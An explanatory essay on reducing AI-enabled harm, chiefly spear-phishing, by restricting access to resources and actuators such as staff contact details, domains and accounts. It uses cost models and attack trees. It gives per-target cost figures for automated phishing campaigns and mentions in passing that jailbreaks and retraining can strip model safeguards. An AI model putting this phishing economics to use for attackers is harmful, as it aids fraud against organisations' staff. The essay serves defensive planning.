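# Restricting access to the resources and actuators that harmful uses of AI depend on

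## What it means to restrict access to key resources

An access restriction makes it harder or more expensive to get something, other than the AI model itself, that a harmful activity needs. Firearms licensing and export controls on chemical weapon ingredients are long-standing examples from outside AI. Such restrictions matter for AI because a model can write, plan and advise, but many of the harms people fear from it also require an address, an account, a material or a machine.

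*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses spear-phishing to explain a general scheme for reducing harm from AI without changing the models. A spear-phisher sends deceptive messages tailored to a particular person, hoping to get information, money or access. Suppose a criminal wants to get into an arms manufacturer's computers and has a capable AI model to write the messages. The criminal still has to find out who works there, what they do and how to contact them, and needs an account to send from. If the company can keep its staff's names and contact details out of reach, the criminal has nobody to send the messages to, however capable the model is.

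### From the model to the harm

One framework divides the path from an AI system to real-world damage into five stages and groups measures by the stage they come just before.

| Stage | In the spear-phishing case | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model | Capability-modifying: train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets to use the model | Capability-modifying: offer it only through an interface the developer controls, and cut off abusers |
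| Use | The criminal automates the writing of spear-phishing messages | Avoidance: make it harder for criminals to get staff names and contact details |
| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Defence: train staff to spot phishing, flag suspect emails, give very few people access to the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: keep some false documents on the servers, give staff with know-how less reason to work for the buyer |

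Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. Avoidance, defence and remedy do neither, and Bernardi and colleagues call the three together "adaptation", by analogy with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that still happens. Each measure is designed for cases where the earlier steps in the chain have already happened. Defence applies once the messages have gone out, and remedy applies once the criminal has the files. False documents count as a remedy because they make the stolen files less useful without preventing the theft. The measure aimed at staff relies on the documents often being hard to use without people who know what they leave out.

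The borders between stages are partly a matter of choice. A real attack has many steps, and Bernardi and colleagues advise people to pick one use, harm or impact that interests them and work out the other stages from there.

### Resources and actuators

Restricting access is a form of avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues propose "limiting the user's or the AI system's access to key resources" needed for an activity, or to the "key actuators" that complete it. They don't define "resources" or "actuators", and their spear-phishing example illustrates only resources.

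A key resource is something a harmful activity needs besides the AI model, such as a list of email addresses, a phone number or a chemical. An actuator is a means of putting a decision into effect in the world, such as an email account, a payment service, a network connection or a machine. Engineers use the word more narrowly, for a part that turns a control signal into movement, like the motor that opens a valve. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this physical sense when it lists sensors and actuators among the "assets" that can increase an AI model's capabilities. The wider sense is more useful for software, because an email account moves nothing physically but is still needed to send a drafted email.

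The same thing can be both a resource and an actuator. A phone number, for example, is a resource when its holder uses it to receive the code that opens a new online account, and an actuator when they use it to call people. Classifying such cases correctly matters little. The distinction is useful because it reminds us to look both for what an attacker has to know or hold and for what they have to act through.

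Restrictions can also apply to "the AI system's" own access. A company that hides its directory restricts a person and whatever software that person runs. Someone who deploys an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search or email) can restrict the system itself by letting it draft messages but not send them. This can help even when no human intends harm. Bernardi and colleagues note that some cases of lost control over AI may have no "user" at all.

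### Making an act difficult and threatening to punish it

People can make a harmful act rarer by making it hard to do or by credibly threatening to punish whoever does it. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025), a literature review for Australia's Sea Power Centre, traces the distinction to the academic Glenn Snyder, who argued in 1960 that a state need not threaten retaliation if it can deny an attacker any gain. Access restrictions are a form of denial, while criminal penalties are a form of punishment. Although courts act after the harm, Bernardi and colleagues also place penalties under avoidance, since their main use is to deter people who have not yet acted.

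The military vocabulary doesn't fit exactly. In *What Deters and Why* (2018), Michael Mazarr and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a deterrent step matters only through its effect on the potential aggressor's perceptions. A missing address, however, works even if the criminal has never heard of the company's policy. The definition of denial in Zilincik and Sweijs's *Beyond deterrence* (2023) accommodates this, because it covers fending off an attack as well as influencing the decision to launch one.

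A second mismatch is that Snyder had in mind armies that can block an invasion, which counts as defence on the five-stage chain because it makes the attack fail. Such armies deter because the enemy expects to fail. Anti-phishing training could in principle deter criminals in the same way, if they learned that a company's staff never fall for phishing.

Rushby reports that several strategists, including Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, judge denial more reliable than punishment. Freedman's reason is that denial gives the defender control if the threat has to be carried out. Their judgement is at best weak support for restrictions aimed at criminals, even though cybercriminals are often hard to punish because they are anonymous and in another country. Mazarr's team at RAND studied only states, and Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, two critics whom Rushby also covers, doubt that denial is feasible against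 newer forms of aggression that stop short of open war.

A closer parallel from criminology is situational crime prevention, which Ron Clarke championed at the British Home Office in the 1980s. It tries to reduce the opportunities for crime rather than change offenders' character or their punishment. Offenders in interviews worry more about getting caught than about what happens afterwards, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*. The standard list of techniques, by Derek Cornish and Clarke, has 25 entries in five families, and the family called "increase the effort" includes controlling tools and weapons. The Center's *Step 39* describes a clear case in which the actuator was a phone line. Hustlers at the Manhattan bus terminal were using public phones to get illegal access to international lines, and reprogramming the phones ended a scam worth millions of dollars.

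Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argue in *Going equipped* that an opportunity for crime is useful only to an offender who has the resources to exploit it. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) updates this idea for online crime. It replaces "effort" with "difficulty" because its aim is less to tire offenders out than to put crimes beyond the capacity of many of them, by limiting access to targets, tools, information and skills. It counts phishing templates and "suckers lists" among the tools, and recommends good security habits partly because they keep information from people who could later use it in a crime. It treats legal deterrence separately.

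### Why not just fix the model?

A developer can train a model to refuse to help criminals. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on that alone.

AI capabilities spread as the price of training falls. The computing power to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates from 2025 data that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about one year behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore have to supervise smaller and smaller actors, eventually perhaps individual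 citizens.

Goemans and colleagues add that users can get more out of a model after its release by letting it compute for longer or by building tools around it. With one such technique, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits these gains, and grant that controlling models remains relevant. But they argue that as widely available abilities improve, more people can reach dangerous results.

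Safeguards also fail, and some developers release models without any. People who hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can strip out its safeguards cheaply, and people who don't can often get round them with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose. Weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after researchers got access. More recently, Bengio and colleagues report that bad actors can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, but that removing harmful material before training resists such retraining ten times better than defences added later. This could help where there is a distinct body of dangerous knowledge to remove, but it is hard to see what a developer would remove to stop spear-phishing, which relies on the ability to write a friendly and plausible email.

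The remaining reason is that limits on models block good uses along with bad ones, a problem known as the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A model that knows no virology is less useful to bioterrorists, but also to medical students. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes the same point about spear-phishing: a developer would struggle to tell phishing messages from marketing emails, so a filter that caught phishing would also interfere with marketing. Access restrictions have this problem too, since a company that hides information about its staff from criminals also hides it from customers.

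All three are reasons to doubt that controlling the model will be enough, but they do not show that any given access restriction works. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures in their longer examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about their merits.

### Borderline cases

Taking a staff directory off a website is an access restriction, because a phisher needs the names and addresses and will find them harder to get unless they are available elsewhere. Anti-phishing training is not an access restriction, because the phisher still has the same addresses, accounts and tools. The training changes only what happens once the message arrives.

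A rule that only a few employees may open the secret files is harder to classify, because the answer depends on which harm one set out to prevent. The rule literally restricts access, but Bernardi and colleagues class it as defence. They are right given the harm they chose, because nobody needs the secrets to send emails that try to obtain them. Under the rule, just as many emails go out, but fewer reach an employee who has anything to give away. If the harm to prevent is instead a foreign state copying the weapon, the files are a key resource for the copying, and the same rule is an access restriction.

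Identity checks for social media accounts count as restricting access to an actuator. The account is the actuator in a propaganda campaign because the posts a model writes, however many, have no effect until someone publishes them. Bernardi and colleagues list "proof of humanity" for new accounts as an avoidance measure against election manipulation, because it makes spreading disinformation through bots harder.

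The last case is a fee for a platform's data interface, which programs use to read from the platform and post to it. Twitter introduced a monthly fee for its interface and said this was partly to cut off bots. By the definition above, the fee is an access restriction because it makes both a resource (the data) and an actuator (automated posting) more expensive. Anderljung and Hazell, however, class it as a measure that mitigates harm once misuse is under way, because it deprives malicious actors of information that would make their misuse more effective. A few pages earlier, they class a small subscription fee for *accounts* as a restriction on capabilities. Perhaps they think a campaign cannot run at all without accounts but can run less effectively without data. That is a difference of degree, and a campaign that depends on automated posting could need the interface as badly as it needs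 the accounts.

Older schemes also contain measures that are hard to classify. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists gender-neutral phone directories, roughly the closest measure there to hiding contact details, under reducing the rewards of crime rather than increasing the effort. The Center's manual lists Caller-ID, whose first commercial use cut obscene calls in New Jersey by 25 percent, as a control on tools, although it removes only the caller's anonymity. The manual advises police not to spend time worrying about where a measure fits, and to use the list to check that they have considered enough options.

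### One measure, two labels

The label does cause confusion in one case. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as their own chain, in which an actor acquires capabilities, the misuse does harm, and others respond. They count "AI-complementing capabilities", the non-AI things that some misuses require, among these capabilities. The ability to design a new toxin is a problem only if someone can also produce and distribute it, and an influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic. By their definition, a platform that requires identity documents to open an account is restricting a capability.

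Bernardi and colleagues classify the same check as adaptation, which they contrast with capability-modifying interventions. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers, and there is no sign that he changed his mind about identity checks. The 2023 paper used "capability" to cover everything an attacker needs, whether or not it involves AI, while the 2024 paper used it only for what AI systems can do and who can use them.

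This matters because both papers judge their categories as a whole. Anderljung and Hazell warn that capability restrictions tend to be blunt, since they act far from the harm and can take account of fewer facts about the case. In a shorter version, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they tell policymakers to prefer later measures where possible. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because it leaves more room for beneficial use. Identity checks would therefore count as blunt under one label and as leaving more room for beneficial use under the other, although how much they hinder honest users depends on how the platform runs them.

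### How much testing these measures have had

Bengio and colleagues treat access restrictions as part of societal resilience, by which they mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Adapting is only one part of their scheme, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for the whole of theirs. Restrictions fall mostly under "resist". For example, Bengio and colleagues list screening synthetic DNA orders and checking who is buying as defences against biological attacks.

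In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged resilience efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Most measures have little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and Bengio and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with people's language, location and economic circumstances. Spending has been modest by the industry's standards. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes, only one of which is technical work on resilience.

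The examples that Bengio and colleagues tabulate come from earlier risks that did not involve AI. For now, anyone judging whether a particular restriction will work has to rely largely on how well similar restrictions worked against people who were not using AI.

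## When a restriction reduces harm

Without direct tests of a restriction, one can still ask what would have to be true for it to work. The case for almost any access restriction rests on four premises:

1. The harmful activity needs the resource.
2. The restriction makes the resource scarcer or more expensive for attackers.
3. Attackers have no substitute that is nearly as cheap.
4. Legitimate users lose less than society gains from the harm prevented.

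If the first three are true, there will be less harm. The fourth decides whether the reduction is worth its price.

Critics can often dispute that a harmful activity needs a particular resource. For example, a phisher without an engineer's email address can still message her on a professional networking site, or call the company's switchboard and ask for her. To answer such critics, the defender has to list the practical routes to the harm and show that they all require the resource. This is easier for a chemical weapon, which nobody can make without ingredients, than for deception, which needs only some way of reaching a person.

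The restriction may also raise attackers' costs very little. Copies of the information may already be circulating, and AI makes it cheap to piece together the rest. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a paper on working out who wrote anonymous posts, warns that attacks on privacy may now be so cheap relative to defences that people have to rethink what counts as private online. A good way to measure a restriction's effect would be for someone with an attacker's tools to try to get the resource with and without the restriction, and record the cost each time. Researchers have begun to publish costs for AI-run searches.

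Making a resource much harder or more expensive to get achieves little if attackers can switch to another source, method or target. This is substitution, which criminologists call displacement. The defender therefore needs to know how difficult and expensive the next-best option is. The defender should also look at how attackers reacted to similar restrictions, since attackers may find options that the defender missed. The most promising resource to restrict is a bottleneck, which every practical route to the harm requires and which has no easy, inexpensive substitute.

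Finally, honest people may lose more than criminals do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) predicts that tight limits on access to AI models with strong hacking abilities would significantly reduce misuse, but would also shut out independent researchers, small security firms and poorer organisations that need those models for defence. A restriction on addresses or chemicals can shut out legitimate users too. Its supporters can respond by estimating how much legitimate use it would prevent, or by proposing a way for honest users to get approval.

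### Attempts, success and damage

The first three premises are matters of degree, so it helps to put numbers on them. The usual measure is expected harm:

> expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals send 100,000 phishing emails a year to the staff of some industry, 0.2 percent of the emails succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A restriction that led criminals to send a quarter fewer emails would prevent $250,000 of that harm, provided they did not do equal damage some other way.

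Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this arithmetic to nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. They break the number of attempts down into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. For one kind of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates. These varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent. This makes access restrictions harder to assess, because they mainly affect the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

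### When crime stops paying

An attacker who wants money has reason to go on as long as the average takings from a target exceed the average cost. If p is the chance of success, v the value of a success to the attacker and c the cost per target, the condition is:

> p × v > c

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in a computing journal, sets out this constraint and argues that cost is mainly what limits cybercrime. If attacks were free, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. The cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money, and the takings have to be averaged over all attempts, including those that fail.

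In this example with invented numbers, a criminal emails the staff of many companies. One email in 500 works (p = 0.2%) and a success brings in $500, so each target is worth $1.00 on average. The criminal can copy an address from a company's online directory for 2 cents, infer it from the person's name and the company's usual address format for 5 cents, or buy it in a leaked list for 10 cents. Finding it through a manual search costs $5. For now, addresses are the only expense.

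| Routes the defenders have closed | Cheapest route left | Cost per target | Expected profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Directory | $0.02 | $0.98 |
| Directory | Inference | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| Directory and inference | Leaked list | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Directory, inference and leaked list | Manual search | $5.00 | –$4.00 |

Closing the directory adds 3 cents to the cost of a target, and closing off inference as well brings the total increase to 8 cents. An address then costs five times as much as before, but the criminal still makes 90 cents per target and has good reason to continue. The attack becomes unprofitable only when manual search is the only option left, because it costs more than the $1.00 a target is worth.

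If the price of an email address rose from 2 cents to 10 cents, a criminal with only $100 could buy 1,000 addresses instead of 5,000, and might send fewer emails for a while. But 1,000 targets bring in $1,000 on average, so the cash shortage would not last.

Small price rises matter more when the attack is only just profitable. If better spam filters cut the chance of success to 0.015 percent, a target is worth 7.5 cents. The directory and inference are still profitable but the leaked list is not, so closing the first two routes now ends the attack. Without the better filters, the same 8 cents was not enough to stop it.

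### How the example compares with a published estimate

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) contains a profit model based on an experiment with 101 volunteers. About 54 percent of recipients clicked the link in emails that AI researched and wrote without human help. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12 percent in the control group. The model uses an industry estimate of $136 for the income from a successful phish. It uses conversion rates from legitimate marketing (median 2.35 percent, range 0.6 to 7.9 percent) for the share of clicks that lead to money, because no credible figure for crime exists.

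Multiplying these together gives revenue of about $1.72 per email at the median rate, and between 44 cents and $5.78 across the range, which includes the invented $1.00. Each email costs the criminal 5 cents for the AI and the sending domain, plus a minute of time worth about 9 cents at the average Russian wage. To make this attack less attractive than an ordinary job in Russia, a restriction would have to add about $1.58 in costs per target at the median rate, or between 30 cents and $5.64 across the range. The true figures are probably lower, since the model leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

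The invented $5 for a manual search is also plausible. When the researchers gathered information on four targets by hand, they spent about 23 minutes per target, which would cost $2.14 at the Russian wage and $13.50 at the American one.

The need for this kind of manual effort once protected most people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of people attacked from those that take effort for each person. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people and have to pick unusually valuable targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names were worth.

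Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models are removing this protection, because an attacker can now tailor an attack to each person without paying anyone. They concede that some such attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025. Searching half a million Enron emails for passwords and other secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models, compared with $1.50 with a conventional tool. But one of those models was more precise than GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price. A restriction that works only because searching is laborious can therefore stop working even if nobody changes or breaks it.

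### Fewer targets and worse choices

A restriction can also work by leaving the attacker with fewer people to attack, even if it doesn't raise the price of an address. In the 2024 phishing model, building the automated system costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's work. At Russian wages and the median conversion rate, the criminal needs 10,213 targets to recover this. If an industry kept all but 5,000 of its staff out of reach, the project would be unprofitable unless the criminal could use the system elsewhere. They probably could, because it can write to anyone with an email address. Coding agents have also probably made such systems cheaper to build since 2024.

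Defenders can also hide the facts that help an attacker choose targets. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* treats this choice as a classification problem. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Without it, their losses on poor targets cancel their profits from good ones.

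In the invented example, suppose one email in 500 works because the criminal writes only to people whose job titles show that they approve payments. If the companies remove the titles and the criminal has to write to staff at random, perhaps one email in 5,000 works. A target is then worth 10 cents, the same as the price of an address from the leaked list. Removing job titles would have done more than closing the directory and inference together, although every address would be as easy to find as before. The article also proposes phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts, which waste an attacker's effort in the same way.

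This works less well against automated attacks. An attacker who spends 2 cents on an address and a fraction of a cent on the message can afford to fail thousands of times for each success worth $500.

### Required steps and alternative steps

Closing the directory did so little because the criminal had other ways to get the same address. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) offers a simple method for analysing such cases. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down in turn. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker needs only one of them, so their combined cost is that of the cheapest. Others are steps that the attacker has to complete together, so their costs add up.

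A tree for the invented phishing attack might look like this:

- Put a phishing email in front of an employee (all three steps required)
  - Get the address (any one of these will do)
    - Copy it from the directory: 2 cents
    - Infer it: 5 cents
    - Buy a leaked list: 10 cents
    - Search by hand: $5
  - Write the message: 0.3 cents
  - Get a domain to send it from: 1 cent

The price of the message is in line with *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which found that generating a tailored email with AI costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents. The price of the domain comes from the 2024 phishing model. A new domain costs about $1, and the criminal replaces it after roughly 100 emails because spam filters start blocking it.

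The total is 3.3 cents per target. Closing the directory raises it to 6.3 cents, because the criminal switches to inference. Making the manual search ten times more expensive does not change the total, because nobody was using it. For the same reason, making one route extremely secure is pointless while a cheap one stays open. Schneier compares longer encryption keys to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, because there are much easier ways to read someone's encrypted mail.

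A measure can add much less security than it seems to, as Schneier's example of breaking into a safe shows. The cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person instead.

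A defender only has to block one required step to stop an attack. The phishing email needs a domain no matter how the criminal found the address, so a high enough price for domains would make the attack unprofitable even with the directory open. But one domain serves 100 emails, so its price would have to rise from $1 to nearly $98 before the criminal lost money, which is far more than most honest buyers would want to pay. The criminal might also send from a stolen account instead of buying a domain.

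The rule that only the cheapest route counts needs care, because the cheapest route depends on the target and the attacker. A leaked list may cover only some of a company's staff, so the cheapest way to attack the rest is different. Attackers also vary in skill, money and willingness to take risks, and a route that is cheap for a professional may be beyond a beginner. Schneier therefore advises analysts to study the attackers as well as the tree. It is also easy to leave attacks out of a tree, so he suggests having someone else add any that the first person missed.

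### Attackers who do not want money

Some attackers are not after profit. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, spying and national security among the motives for attacks on computers. The phishing profit model excludes attacks such as the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who was running Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, because disruption is hard to price.

For such people, the condition p × v > c doesn't give a useful cut-off, since nobody knows v and it may be enormous. A $5 search would deter someone who emails thousands of strangers for $1 each, but not someone determined to reach a particular engineer. The same is true of a thief with a rich buyer. If an arms manufacturer's files would fetch $1 million, even a 0.2 percent chance of success makes each employee worth $2,000 to the thief, who could easily pay for a manual search.

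Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace profit with the time that people are willing to spend. Their model estimates the danger from beginners who use an AI assistant to attempt large-scale harm:

> expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year and D is the damage from a success. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

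To see what this means for a restriction, imagine ten would-be saboteurs. The least patient would spend two weeks on a plan, the next four weeks, and so on up to 20. The plan takes ten weeks and always works for anyone who completes it, so six of them succeed. Then a restriction on some material adds six weeks, and only the three who would spend 16 weeks or more still succeed. An extra three weeks would have stopped two of the six. A moderate delay thus has a moderate effect, whereas in the phishing example a rise in cost had no effect at all until it wiped out the profit. (Real profit-seekers differ in their costs and takings, so for them too the change would be less abrupt.)

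Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed in their model, and measures outside the AI system reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. In reality, some saboteurs would hear about the restriction and never start, but the expected harm is the same whether they give up before starting or later.

The restriction prevents less harm if the patient attackers are also the most dangerous. Carlini and colleagues point out that states planning sophisticated attacks already have the resources they need. If seven of the ten saboteurs give up, but the other three would have done most of the damage, harm falls by much less than 70 percent.

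### What makes a resource governable

Some resources are much easier to restrict than others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make computing power a good target for governments:

- **Detectable.** Outsiders can find out who has it. A supercomputer for AI contains tens of thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
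- **Excludable.** Whoever holds it can stop others from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect an unwanted user.
- **Quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips, measure their performance and set thresholds.
- **Few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only one other company, ASML, produces.

They rate the other ingredients of AI development lower on nearly every count:

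| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A list of staff email addresses does badly by these standards. The company can't see who has a copy or stop them from using it. It can count the names on the list but not the copies, and people can get the same names from many other places. Data and algorithms suffer from what Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". Once someone has downloaded a file, they can easily share it, even if the publisher deletes the original. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Information therefore needs to be restricted before it is published. Chips are different,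 because two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time.

These properties mainly affect whether a restriction will raise attackers' costs and whether attackers can find another supplier, not whether the harm requires the resource. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that the most advanced AI models need large amounts of computing power, but they admit that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little. Governability also doesn't determine what honest users lose. To limit that loss, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls periodically. They also worry that rules on access to information will hold back people who obey the law while others ignore the rules.

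### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for the balance between the harm a measure prevents and the legitimate use it hinders:

> Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use, before anyone intervenes:

> Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

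The Targetedness Ratio compares the measure's effects on the two:

> Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (average reduction in harm per affected misuse ÷ average reduction in value per affected use)

Anderljung and Hazell's text defines the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse, but their formula is the inverse. The formula is the version to follow because it gives better-targeted measures a higher ratio, which is how they use the term elsewhere. Multiplied out, the whole expression is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a result above 1 favours the measure.

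In an invented example, a company's online directory gets 10,000 legitimate look-ups a year, worth $2 each, and 50 by phishers, which cause $1,000 of harm each on average. The Value Ratio is (50 ÷ 10,000) × (1,000 ÷ 2) = 2.5. The company could remove the directory or show it only to customers who log in. Either way, phishers who lose access mostly get the addresses elsewhere, so the harm per affected misuse falls by just 10 percent. Legitimate users who lose access have to ring the switchboard, which reduces the value of the look-up by 40 percent.

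| | Remove the directory | Require a login |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses affected | 100% | 90% |
| Legitimate uses affected | 100% | 10% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Misuse-Use Tradeoff | 0.63 | 5.6 |
| Harm prevented | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Legitimate value lost | $8,000 | $800 |

Removing the directory prevents slightly more harm than the login does, but only the login is worthwhile. Substitution keeps the harm prevented low in both columns. If phishers had no substitute for the directory, the harm per affected misuse might fall by 80 percent, and even removing the directory would be worthwhile.

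The formula leaves out the cost of running the measure. A login system that cost $5,000 a year would turn the good bargain into a loss. Wider effects are also easy to undercount. Anderljung and Hazell note that academics who lose access to AI models can no longer examine the models' flaws for everyone's benefit. But preventing misuse can make a technology more valuable to honest people. They cite an estimate that internet users would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, in which case far fewer people would use email.

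### Acting early or late

Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures because they expect them to have better Targetedness Ratios. Early on, harmful and legitimate uses can be hard to tell apart. In their example, a question to an AI model about the best ways to hack a certain network could come from a criminal or from a professional testing its security. They argue that this is partly why the police mostly pursue crimes that people have committed and do less to pre-empt them. Access restrictions often face the same difficulty. A salesperson and a phisher look up an address in the same way, but only the phisher then sends a fake request for a password, which a filter can look for.

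They still favour restricting what attackers can obtain under three conditions. One is that later measures do not work well enough. Nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against, and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop them from spreading.

A restriction is also easier to justify when the harm is very large. If the harm outweighs a tool's benefits, the restriction is justified even if it makes the tool useless. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs. If the benefits are greater but the harm would still be severe, as with drug-discovery software that can also design toxins, it is worth spending more to develop a well-targeted restriction.

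The remaining condition is that the early measure barely affects legitimate use. Often such a measure makes later ones work better without blocking anything itself. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of invisible marks in AI-generated images, which help platforms label the images. An identity check on new accounts could work similarly if it let the police trace fraudsters, although it would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

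By these standards toxins are a strong case for acting early, since there are countless places to attack and little chance of limiting the damage afterwards. The case is weaker for spear-phishing. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures against it may be those that act after the criminal sends the message, such as software that flags an address suspiciously similar to a known contact's. But they reached this view mainly by considering limits on language models. A company can also act early by hiding its staff's contact details, which doesn't make any model less useful.

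## Hiding staff contact details from spear-phishers

A spear-phisher has to choose someone to attack, learn about that person, get a message to them and make them believe it. Different details about a company's staff help at different stages. Hiding email addresses, for instance, makes it harder to send the message but no harder to choose or research a target.

### What a phisher needs at each stage

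Suppose a phisher wants an engineering firm to pay a false invoice. They need to choose someone who can approve payments, and job titles on the firm's website or a professional networking site may show who that is. Then they learn what they can about this person, such as who their boss is, which suppliers they deal with and when the boss will be away. They also need the person's email address or phone number. Finally, they have to deceive the person, perhaps with an email in the finance director's name that mentions a real supplier and asks for payment by Friday because the director is about to get on a plane.

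The order can vary. Someone who has bought a leaked list starts with the addresses and only has to work out which are worth using.

| Detail withheld | Stages affected | What gets harder | What the phisher can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Learning, reaching | Looking people up elsewhere and working out their addresses | Write to a shared address such as accounts@ |
| Roles | Choosing | Telling who can approve payments or open valuable files | Write to many people at random |
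| Email addresses | Reaching | Sending the message | Infer the address from the name, or use another channel |
| Phone numbers | Reaching, deceiving | Calling or texting, or ringing to back up a false email | Ask the switchboard to put them through |
| Reporting lines | Deceiving | Posing as the right manager | Pose as a supplier, a bank or the IT department |

Some of these details reveal others. For example, a firm that publishes everyone's name gains little by hiding their email addresses, because a phisher can usually infer them. Hiding reporting lines makes a phishing email less convincing but doesn't stop anyone from sending it, so on the five-stage chain it counts as defence more than avoidance.

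The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends hiding staff details mainly for this last reason. In *Phishing attacks*, guidance last reviewed in February 2024, the NCSC warns that attackers use what they find on websites and social media to make spear-phishing messages more convincing. Making those messages less convincing is a more modest and more realistic aim than leaving criminals with nobody to write to. A phisher who can find out nothing about a clerk may still manage to email the clerk, but has to send something more generic.

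### What an organisation can do

The NCSC sorts its advice into four layers: make it difficult for attackers to reach staff, help staff to spot and report phishing, limit the damage from undetected emails, and respond quickly to incidents. Hiding information belongs to the first layer. The NCSC suggests asking which details website visitors need, and which are unnecessary for them but useful to an attacker. It advises particular care with senior people such as board members, who have access to valuable assets.

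Under this test, the engineering firm would publish a much shorter directory. Customers need to know how to contact the sales team, but they don't need the name, manager or mobile number of the person who approves invoices. If some customers need the full list, the firm can put it behind a login.

Many organisations also replace personal addresses with role addresses such as press@ or accounts@, which deliver to a shared mailbox. A contact form hides even the shared address, because the visitor types a message into a web page and the organisation's server passes it on. The organisation can also block attachments on the form.

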